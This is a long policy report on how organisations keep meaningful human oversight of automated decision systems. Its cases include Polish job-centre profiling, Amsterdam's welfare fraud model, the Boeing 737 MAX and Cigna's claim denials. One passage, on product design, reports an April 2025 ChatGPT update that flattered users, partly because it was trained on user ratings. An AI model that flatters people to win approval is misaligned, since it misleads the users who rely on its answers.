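From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three "profiles" that determined what help they could apply for. The software took eight facts from existing records, and a counsellor entered answers to 16 more questions during an interview. The software then added up points and recommended a profile. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, lost access to nearly all the usual programmes. Like Robodebt, the system used simple rules and was not AI.

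Counsellors had the final say on classifications but rarely changed them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite a ministry figure from 2015 showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of classifications. Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed at least one. A later estimate cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur puts the rate below 4%.

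Counsellors had to type a justification to change the computer's answer, but not to accept it. The software displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and the ministry could check those records. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. They also had little time to form their own view. There were 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per required question.

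The ministry had no good evidence that the system was accurate enough that staff would seldom need to correct it. Internal documents show that the ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. It later changed the targets to 15%, 70% and 15% without telling the public, and expected the change to affect the classification of more than a tenth of unemployed people. Counsellors could move individuals to another profile but could not change these targets. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the formula failed basic methodological standards.

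The 0.58% also excludes what counsellors did before the computer produced its answer. The list of 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for some homeless people. Others chose answers that would produce the profile they thought was right. An official who looked only at the recorded changes would have concluded that staff agreed with the software.

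An agency could make human involvement more than "a token gesture" by asking counsellors for a short reason in a random sample of all cases, whether or not they agree with the computer. This would remove the penalty for disagreeing and show whether counsellors had thought about the cases where they agreed. The phrase "a token gesture" comes from EU guidance, which the Dutch data protection authority quotes in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025).

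The government withdrew the system in 2019, largely for reasons other than overrides. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. In 2018, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, had set out which personal data it could use.

### Consulting caseworkers and the people affected

Caseworkers know which answers are missing from a form, and benefit recipients know which documents they won't be able to find. The Royal Commission recommended consulting frontline staff and advocacy groups before a new scheme starts, testing it with recipients, and making senior officials spend some time serving the public. *Humans in the Loop* (2025), a paper by the US civil liberties group CDT, adds that current recipients in particular need a real say in decisions about AI.

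From 2019, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a machine-learning model to pick out welfare applications for closer investigation. An investigation can involve handing over bank records or an unannounced home visit, and more than half of the investigations into applications found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. In autumn 2021, it presented the plan for consultation to its Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives.

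In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam lists three objections:

- The model used facts such as year of birth, and treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregular applications was out of proportion. The council's letter put fraud at around 3% of applications.
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

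The city removed age and some other variables but went ahead. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) quotes the project manager, who thought that the whole council would never have supported the idea and that the group had "too much emotion". He may have been right about how the council would respond, but the city asked for its advice after two years of work. By then the city was ready to discuss which variables to use, while the council wanted to discuss whether to build the model at all. Elected city councillors had even less influence, since they heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

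An agency should ask these groups about the problem before it chooses a product, and it should pay recipients for their time. It need not give them a veto, but it should have to publish a reply to each objection, explaining why if it overrules them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, suggested another use for the technology, which was to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. Recipients might well have proposed something similar if the city had asked what they needed. Amsterdam discontinued the Participation Council in 2024.

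### Writing control into the contract

In the Australian, Polish and Dutch schemes, public bodies controlled the design themselves. An agency that buys a finished product has less power, and most of it disappears when the agency signs. The contract should therefore include at least these terms:

- The agency owns a log of every output, with the data used, the software version and any change made by staff, and can export it without the supplier's help.
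- Staff can change any individual result in the software itself.
- The agency can alter thresholds, switch off features or stop the system immediately, without a penalty or the supplier's consent.
- The supplier announces updates in advance, and the agency can test and refuse them.
- Courts, auditors and independent experts can examine the rules, the model and the test results.
- The supplier's fee does not depend on how many people the system flags or how much money it recovers.
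- When the contract ends, the supplier hands over all records and helps with the change to another system.

Suppliers will resist giving outside experts access, citing trade secrecy, and a government may add that fraudsters could exploit published rules. Poland's labour ministry used the fraud argument to keep its scoring formula secret until a court ruled against it in 2016. The worry had some basis, since AlgorithmWatch says a few unemployed people used the published rules to influence their results. But secrecy also hid the quotas from the parliament and the public. Agencies can give auditors and courts the full details, tell each person which facts counted in their case, and withhold only the details that would help someone cheat.

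Privacy law need not prevent outside scrutiny either. Amsterdam could not release individual records to the journalists at Lighthouse Reports, so the journalists designed tests that the city ran on its own computers, and the city sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says this took a lot of time and some trust. The process also showed how hard such work is for a public body, because Amsterdam has its own data scientists and still could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

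Many agencies have no data scientists, so they depend on the supplier to tell them whether its product works. Several small agencies could share a testing team. If an agency can't get that help, it should buy only systems whose results its own staff can check by hand. It also needs to keep enough people who know how to do the work without the software. Otherwise, it can't use its contractual right to stop the system without leaving claimants unpaid.

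### Testing against current practice

Amsterdam's tests were better than most but left important questions unanswered. The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits. It had learned how to weigh these characteristics from 3,400 past investigations. Before the pilot, the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

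The city had to decide what a fair result would be. One table in Lighthouse Reports' analysis of the first model shows why this was hard:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of flagged applicants who had done nothing to justify it | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Whether Amsterdam's model was unfair to Dutch or non-Dutch applicants depended on how fairness was measured. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to face a needless investigation, but flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, improving one measure makes others worse. Amsterdam chose to measure fairness by the risk of a needless investigation, because such an investigation harms the person who goes through it.

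The city also measured its caseworkers by the same standard, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than others. The data team then changed how much weight the model gave to past cases from different nationalities, and most of the model's bias against migrants disappeared.

Bias reappeared in the pilot, which ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations mostly rose, while an investigation's chance of finding a real problem hardly changed. The city reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but it also calls the bias results inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published its data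 and method, so its version is easier to check.

A better-designed pilot might have settled the disagreement. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. An agency should have the model and the caseworkers screen every application independently, then investigate every applicant whom either flags, plus a random sample of the rest to find errors that both missed.

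The agency should also work out beforehand how many cases it needs. Amsterdam's caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. At that rate, 1,600 applications would lead to 112 investigations, of which perhaps 60 would be unjustified. If equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean about 33 women and 27 men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers did, but at the caseworkers' rate a short pilot may be too small to show whether a system discriminates.

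### Appeals, and deciding when to stop

People could dispute a Robodebt debt only if they could work out how the department had calculated it and find evidence against it. To make an appeal usable, the agency should first send a letter showing the figures it relied on, in this case the income it assumed for each fortnight. It should then obtain any records it has the power to demand, and finish the review before collecting any money. The Royal Commission recommended pausing collection during a review wherever the law allows it.

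Appeals can also warn an agency that a whole system is wrong, if senior officials hear about them. The inquiry recommended that Services Australia, which now runs these payments, identify tribunal cases that raise important legal or policy questions and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended that the tribunal publish its significant social security decisions. Without these steps, an agency can lose one case after another, repay each person who appealed and keep charging everyone else. A small number of appeals is weak evidence that a system works, because people who don't understand a decision, or are afraid of the agency, may pay without appealing.

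Before launch, the agency should write down the conditions under which it would end the project and who will make that decision. That person should not be the one who promised the savings. An agency using a fraud model might end the project if the model flags more people than caseworkers do, if fewer than half the flagged applications contain a real error, or if more than one appeal in five succeeds. The right thresholds depend on the service, but the agency should publish them before the first results arrive.

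Amsterdam wanted its model to flag fewer people as suspects, catch more real errors and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. When the pilot failed to show this, the project team wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official in charge, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It had projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

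When the city stopped the pilot, applicants went back to being assessed by caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch citizens. One of the data scientists complained that this was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the process, then postponed it several times. The pilot had measured how unfairly the existing system treated people, which is information few agencies have, and the city could have used it without any AI.

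## Changing how companies design AI products

A public agency can bargain over a contract, but it can only buy what companies have chosen to build. By the time a buyer sees a product, its developers have decided what the screen shows, which actions a user can undo and how much they expect the user to check.

### From first idea to release

In an invented example, a software company plans an AI agent to handle refund requests for online shops. Before choosing a model, its designers spend two weeks watching customer service staff at work. They find that a third of the messages only ask where a parcel is, which a link to the courier's database can answer without AI. The rest are claims about damaged or missing goods, where staff have to judge whether the customer is right. In its design principles, *UX design for agents*, Microsoft likewise tells teams to start from the customer's problem, because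 many problems don't need AI.

The team then writes down what staff must be able to see, change and undo, and how it will check each requirement.

| Staff must be able to | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| See | The customer's message and photo, and the shop rule the agent applied | Ask staff to explain 20 of the agent's proposals |
| Change | The amount of a refund, and the limit above which the agent must ask | Lower the limit and confirm that it applies to the next claim |
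| Undo | Any refund for 24 hours, because the payment waits that long | Cancel 20 refunds and confirm that no money has left |

The 24-hour wait makes a payment reversible but delays refunds for honest customers. Engineers can add it easily now, but doing so will be hard once they have connected the agent to a bank.

Early testing is harder for AI than for ordinary software. Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* that mock-ups are a poor test of AI systems, partly because the systems change and make unpredictable errors. They suggest asking people to compare short written descriptions of two versions of a product. This shows which version people say they want, but not which mistakes they would catch. To learn that, the company also needs to test a working prototype with staff from several shops, including a very busy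 one.

It should measure how the staff and the agent perform together, and compare that with the staff alone:

| | Staff time per 1,000 claims | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 100 hours | 30 |
| Version 1: the agent proposes and staff approve | 33 hours | 45 |
| Version 2: staff look at the photo and give a first view before the proposal appears | 50 hours | 24 |

The sales team will prefer version 1, which saves two-thirds of the work. If the company decided before the test that the product must not cause more wrong decisions than staff make on their own, it can release only version 2.

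To enforce that rule when the launch date is close, the company should name one person who can delay the release. This person's bonus shouldn't depend on the date, and they shouldn't report to the head of the product. The chief executive could overrule them, but only in writing, with reasons that go to the board.

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows why measurements alone aren't enough. The company released an update to ChatGPT's underlying model that made the chatbot flatter users, and withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that automatic tests and trials with a sample of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company promised to let such judgements block a release even when the measurements are favourable.

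### Microsoft's guidelines and what followed

Microsoft published some of the best-known advice on designing AI products in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), which reduced 168 recommendations from research and industry to 18 guidelines. These include making clear how often the system may make mistakes, making wrong outputs easy to correct or dismiss, explaining why the system did what it did, and letting users control its behaviour through global settings.

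To test the guidelines, 49 people who worked in or studied interface design looked for examples in 20 popular products, such as email programs, music services and route planners. They found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. Products were good at showing information relevant to what the user was doing. They often broke the guidelines that matter most for human control, which call for products to explain their actions, state their reliability and offer overall settings.

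Customers seem to want the features that were missing. Li and colleagues ran a survey on each guideline, and 16 of the surveys worked as planned. In those, 904 of 1,043 people (87%) preferred the product described as following the guideline. For the guideline on explanations, 64 of 65 did. But respondents only read about imaginary office software, and they liked AI more than the American public does.

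One of the two failed surveys may be the most useful to a designer. It compared a product that offered designs "you might like" with one that offered designs "you will like", to test whether people took "might" as a warning that the system could be wrong. Of 60 people, 22 couldn't tell the two descriptions apart, and another 20 noticed the different word but didn't take it as a sign of how well the product worked. Yet a tester in the 2019 study had cited a music service's "we think you'll like" as a clear example of following the reliability guideline. If one suggestion in ten is wrong, the screen should show that figure.

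Microsoft's list also has a gap because it drew on existing products. An early version included telling the user when to take control and handing over to a person where appropriate. The researchers found few products that did either, and folded both into a broader guideline about what a system should do when it is uncertain.

Microsoft has since turned the guidelines into a collection of design patterns, the *HAX Design Library*. Under its newer principles for agents, people must be able to see and control what an agent does in the background, and to switch it off. Agents should also be "largely invisible", so designers have to reconcile the two aims through logs and dashboards, which busy people may not open. *Designing The Internet of Agents* (Scibelli, Gonzalez Papaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco gives developers a software kit along with its design advice. Neither Microsoft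 study measured whether following the guidelines reduces people's errors, so a company that adopts them still has to test its own product.

### A car plant and a pump maker

Two German-led case studies show what happens after a product reaches its users. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) examines predictive maintenance, in which software analyses sensor data and warns that a machine may be about to fail.

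The first case is the chassis division of a German car manufacturer, with about 1,500 staff. The project team first wrote the warning rules from workers' experience, then concluded that machine learning could do this better. Early tests produced many false alarms. A plant operator had to inspect the machine after each one, so operators began to save up warnings and decide for themselves which were urgent.

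Managers and operators disagreed about who should be able to correct the system. Managers considered limiting this to a few "key users" because they worried that operators might alter the warning thresholds to give themselves less work. Operators replied that key users would be too far from the machines to know which warnings mattered. One option was to let operators try out a change at once and have a team of operators, foremen and specialists decide whether to keep it. This would address the managers' worry if the software recorded every change and the team checked each one against past breakdowns. Herrmann doesn't report which option the company chose.

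The second case is a pump manufacturer that monitors pumps at its customers' sites. Its software already warned when a reading crossed a fixed threshold, and the company added machine learning to find unusual patterns that no rule covered. When the AI flags something, service technicians and data analysts work out the cause together. If the problem is real, they protect the customer's pump and then add a new rule to the older software. From then on, anyone who gets that warning can see the rule behind it.

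This takes extra work and is only possible when people can find the cause of what the AI has detected. But it gives technicians a lasting influence on the system, and they and the system learn from each other. The staff felt in control as a result. Herrmann has no figures on breakdowns, false alarms or costs in either company, and says that his wider conclusions lack empirical support. The car plant study also rests on only four in-depth interviews. The cases are therefore more useful as examples for companies to try than as proof of the benefits.

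### The Boeing 737 MAX

The evidence is much stronger on what can happen when a company skips these steps. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one.

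On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 six minutes after take-off, killing 157. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed the crashes on Boeing's assumptions and secrecy and on weak supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

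The pilots did have a way to stop MCAS. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and an off-duty pilot in the spare seat told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the part MCAS was moving. The next day's crew didn't know this had happened, so in the terms Sterz and colleagues use, they had causal power but lacked epistemic access.

Boeing had made that ignorance more likely. It rejected a light to show that MCAS was active, and got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An alert that should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, and Boeing had known this since 2017. Killoran and Park attribute this silence to the developers' belief that the software was too reliable for pilots to need to know about it. Money was probably a reason too. Boeing's notes from a 2013 meeting include a warning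 that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training.

Any warning that pilots needed training undermined a promise Boeing had made to sell the 737 MAX against Airbus's A320neo. It had told airlines that pilots of the older 737 could switch to the MAX without time in a simulator, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if that turned out to be wrong.

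Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and respond within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. This user test had exposed the problem, but the assumption stayed in the safety analysis.

The FAA might have caught this, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, a practice that Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* calls nearly universal in manufacturing. These employees were supposed to act for the regulator and had formal authority to object, but Boeing paid and promoted them, and they had little protection if they did object. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

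Both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours, and a design that needs better pilots than these is a poor one. Others have blamed the pilots' skill and the airlines' maintenance, and maintenance may have played a part. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. If they were right, a company can follow all the rules and still build something its users can't control.

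The 737 MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and can't keep pushing the nose down, and pilots train for it in a simulator. That December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems like MCAS, the FAA must approve the company employees who do work on its behalf, and companies may not pressure those employees. The law also required the FAA to review its assumptions about how pilots react. The law did not quickly change Boeing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and a month later a group of experts set up under the law reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and its staff on safety culture.

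MCAS differs from AI products in ways that mostly make the problem harder for AI companies. It followed fixed rules, so engineers could work out exactly what it had done, which is often impossible with a machine-learning model. Pilots are licensed and train for emergencies, while most users of AI products have no training. A crash is impossible to hide, but nobody may ever notice that a hiring tool has rejected the wrong people. AI companies' one advantage is that they can withdraw a bad update in hours, as OpenAI did. Delegated certification has a close parallel in the EU's AI Act, which lets the providers of most listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

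### Why companies skip these steps

AI companies face commercial pressures similar to Boeing's sales promise. The first company to launch may win customers who won't switch later, so each extra month of testing seems to help a competitor. Engagement metrics reward a product for pleasing its users, even when that doesn't serve them. OpenAI trained its flattering update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks contributed to the problem.

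Labour savings push in the same direction. Version 1 of the refund agent saves a shop 17 more hours per 1,000 claims than version 2, and the shop can see this on its wage bill. The 21 extra mistakes affect customers, many of whom will give up without complaining. Some of Herrmann's interviewees imagined a similar arrangement for maintenance, in which the AI would order parts and schedule repairs while one supervisor approved each step for a whole series of machines. Plant operators thought such a supervisor would lack the experience to judge the warnings.

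Many companies have hired responsible-AI staff to resist these pressures, but usually give them little power. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners and found that companies often acted only after outside pressure, and seldom rewarded staff for the work. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, interviewed 25 and found that product launches took priority, ethical improvements were hard to express in the numbers managers used, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships staff relied on to persuade colleagues. Staff who raised problems also took some risk with their careers. Interviews like these can't show how common such problems are, but the two studies largely agree.

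Microsoft, which wrote the 18 guidelines, also had an "ethics and society" team that helped product designers apply its principles. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 people in 2020, that a reorganisation cut it to about seven in 2022, and that Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023 as it rushed to put OpenAI's models into its products. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said it was still investing in the work. In May 2024, OpenAI broke up its team for controlling future, more powerful AI, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the company's computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

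A company can have good reasons to close a central team, such as moving its specialists into product groups where they see problems earlier. The number of specialists is therefore a poor guide to how serious a company is. It would be more useful to know how often they have delayed a release and what happened to them afterwards.

### What could change the incentives

Liability makes a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on someone else. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective system can claim compensation without proving that the company was careless, and a court can order the company to disclose evidence. But the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not a job or university place that someone should have got, so it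 gives the provider of the admissions tool little reason to change its design. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

Insurers could charge less to companies that test how people perform with their products, as Shneiderman hoped. To set such prices, they need data on past claims, and they have little for AI. Some are avoiding the risk instead. Since January 2026, Verisk, which supplies standard policy wordings to US insurers, has offered wordings that exclude claims arising from generative AI. A large company without cover has a stronger reason to be careful because it would pay for any harm itself, but a small one might go bankrupt and leave its victims without compensation.

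Business customers can act sooner than courts or insurers. A large retailer could refuse to buy the refund agent without the table of joint results, and insist on repeating the test with its own staff. The contract terms suggested above for public agencies would suit private buyers too. This works only if the buyer cares about the errors, and a buyer who mainly wants to cut staff may not.

Employees often care more, because they have to work with the product. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, a body elected by the staff, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. The warning system at the car plant would probably need this agreement, since operators had to document how they dealt with each warning. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess AI can also call in an expert at the employer's expense. But in January 2024,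 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did there.

Unions can win similar rights by bargaining. The Writers Guild of America, which represents US film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The agreement that ended the strike bars studios from requiring writers to use AI software, and studios must tell writers when they give them material that AI produced. Writers gained control over when they use AI, but not over how developers design it. The pump technicians could change their system, but no contract protected their right to do so. Few workers have both contractual protection and influence over design, and those with neither a union nor scarce skills will find it hard to get either.

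### What it costs

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected the provider of a typical high-risk system costing €170,000 to spend €6,000–7,000 on meeting the requirements and perhaps another €3,000–7,500 on having compliance verified. Together that is 5–9% of the price. A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality management system would cost far more, at €193,000–330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. A company with a single product may not survive that cost, because it has no other products to spread it across. These forecasts were made before the rules were final, and they leave out the income a company loses by launching later.

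In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. According to the settlement, Boeing had saved $243.6 million by avoiding simulator training, about a tenth of what it agreed to pay. Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* that the grounding had cost the company billions more.

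Even so, the comparison doesn't prove that careful design is always profitable. On the settlement figures alone, a company that cared only about money would gain from skipping the training if it thought the chance of such a disaster was below one in ten. Most AI products will never cause anything as visible as a plane crash, and the companies that sell them will seldom pay for the smaller harms their products cause. The business case is strongest where a company soon bears the consequences of its mistakes, as the pump maker does when a customer's pump breaks down. Elsewhere, it depends on the law or on customers and workers with enough power to insist on careful design.

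The Commission also estimated that human oversight would cost an organisation using a high-risk system €5,000–8,000 a year. At €40 an hour, €8,000 would pay for 200 hours of oversight, or 80 seconds for each of the 9,000 applications received by the university in the admissions example.

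## Giving the people who supervise AI enough time, authority and protection

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims for medical tests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from Cigna's internal documents.

### Cigna's claim reviews

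Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), used simple matching rules and no machine learning. For each test or treatment, Cigna listed the diagnoses that qualified for payment. If a claim's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employed to review claims. Former staff told ProPublica that these doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. One said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

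Cigna denied Nick van Terheyden's claim for a $350 blood test, which his doctor had ordered to check for vitamin D deficiency. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary, although it had found a deficiency. The Cigna doctor who signed the denial letter had rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna turned down van Terheyden's appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a patient needs a test to document one. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. Few patients get that far, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal a PxDx denial.

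Cigna disputes much of this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' positions, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement that PxDx speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap tests and is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". According to the statement, patients have already been treated by the time of the review, and most pay nothing extra after a denial. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether services were medically necessary.

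Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed some of their claims and let others continue. Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that this wording does not let an algorithm decide, even if a director "pushes the button". He also wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request, as the patients alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has to assume that the allegations are true, so he made no finding about how the reviews really worked.

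No court has yet decided whether PxDx was lawful. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026 and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked in October to represent 3 million people.

### What a longer review would have cost

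Completing 300,000 reviews takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, or 25,000 hours at five minutes each. The table is based on the assumption that a doctor works 320 hours in two months and costs $150 an hour.

| Time per claim | Total hours | Full-time doctors needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 | $15,000 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 16 | $750,000 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 78 | $3,750,000 |

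If a law requires a doctor to review each denial but sets no rule on staffing, an insurer can technically comply at very little cost. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires competent overseers but sets no limit on their workload.

Whether an insurer saves money by rejecting claims can depend on how thoroughly it reviews them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per rejected claim. A five-minute review at the assumed rate would cost $12.50, leaving most of that saving. But former executives told ProPublica that the traditional process, in which a nurse screened each claim before a doctor reviewed it, could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. At that price, Cigna would have spent less by continuing to pay for the tests.

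Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, said that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors and would add to the cost of medicine. He also said the system stopped payment for care that was unneeded or even harmful. If the matching rules are that good, an insurer could argue for openly using them to decide claims, with an easy appeal for patients whose claims are wrongly denied. Patients would then at least know that no doctor had looked at their case. But Muney's argument can't justify paying a doctor to sign a decision they haven't considered.

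### What California's SB 1120 changed

California law already allowed only a doctor or another competent, licensed professional to deny care on medical grounds. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, also requires that person to review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where it applies, and the patient's individual circumstances. A software tool may not itself deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid the rules by showing that its tool is simple. It also covers reviews that take place after treatment.

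A doctor who saw only a procedure code and a diagnosis code would struggle to meet this standard. SB 1120 therefore covers the evidence a reviewer needs fairly well, but it is much weaker on time. It sets only maximum times for a decision: five business days for an ordinary request, 72 hours for an urgent one and 30 days for a review after treatment. An insurer with too few doctors can either miss these deadlines, which a regulator can easily see, or shorten each review, which is harder to detect.

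SB 1120 gives the decision to the professional and forbids tools to "supplant" their judgement. However, it does not protect a doctor whose employer punishes them for approving too many claims. The California Department of Insurance's guidance on the law, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), deals largely with discrimination and does not mention caseloads or review times.

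Regulators could do more with the powers they have. They can inspect the tools, and insurers must describe in their written procedures how they oversee those tools. An inspector who also asked for the number of denials per doctor per hour would have quickly spotted a system like PxDx. Four more states (Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas) passed laws on insurers' use of AI in the first eight months of 2025, according to the AMA's *State Legislative Activity* (2025).

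### Setting up the overseer's job

An organisation can work out how many overseers it needs before it starts using a system. Suppose an insurer's software will flag 12,000 claims a month for possible denial (all figures here are invented). The insurer first tests reviewers at several speeds on claims with planted errors. They catch 45% of the errors at two minutes per claim, 70% at four, 80% at six and 82% at eight, so the insurer plans for an average of six minutes. It also finds that one claim in ten needs a specialist for another 25 minutes.

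The ordinary reviews will take 1,200 hours a month and the specialist ones 500. Each employee is paid for 150 hours a month, but leave, training and other duties take up 50 of them. The insurer therefore needs 17 people, five of them specialists. If it can afford only ten, they will have time for about 7,000 claims, so it should flag 7,000 and pay the rest. If it flagged all 12,000, the specialist reviews would still take 500 of the 1,000 hours available, leaving two and a half minutes for each ordinary review.

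The minimum time works best as a limit on each reviewer's daily caseload, which lets them spend two minutes on an easy claim and 15 on a difficult one. A timer that locks the screen for six minutes delays reviewers who have already found the answer, and those who don't want to read the file can wait for it to run out.

Managers should consult the people who do the work before setting how long each decision should take. In early 2022, Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Debby Day, a former medical director there, recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do the job well in that time. Her account comes from a later ProPublica report, which the doctors' group PNHP republished.

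Reviewers also need to see the evidence behind an output. For a medical claim, the patient's record, the rule or factors that led to the flag, and the treating doctor's phone number should be on the same screen as the claim. If opening the record takes four minutes of a six-minute review, the reviewer has two minutes left to think about the claim.

Authority is harder to provide, because employers can take it away without changing anyone's formal powers. UnitedHealth, another US insurer, used a tool called nH Predict to forecast how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than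 five hours, so an employee whose own judgement led them to depart from the forecast by even one day would have been far outside the target.

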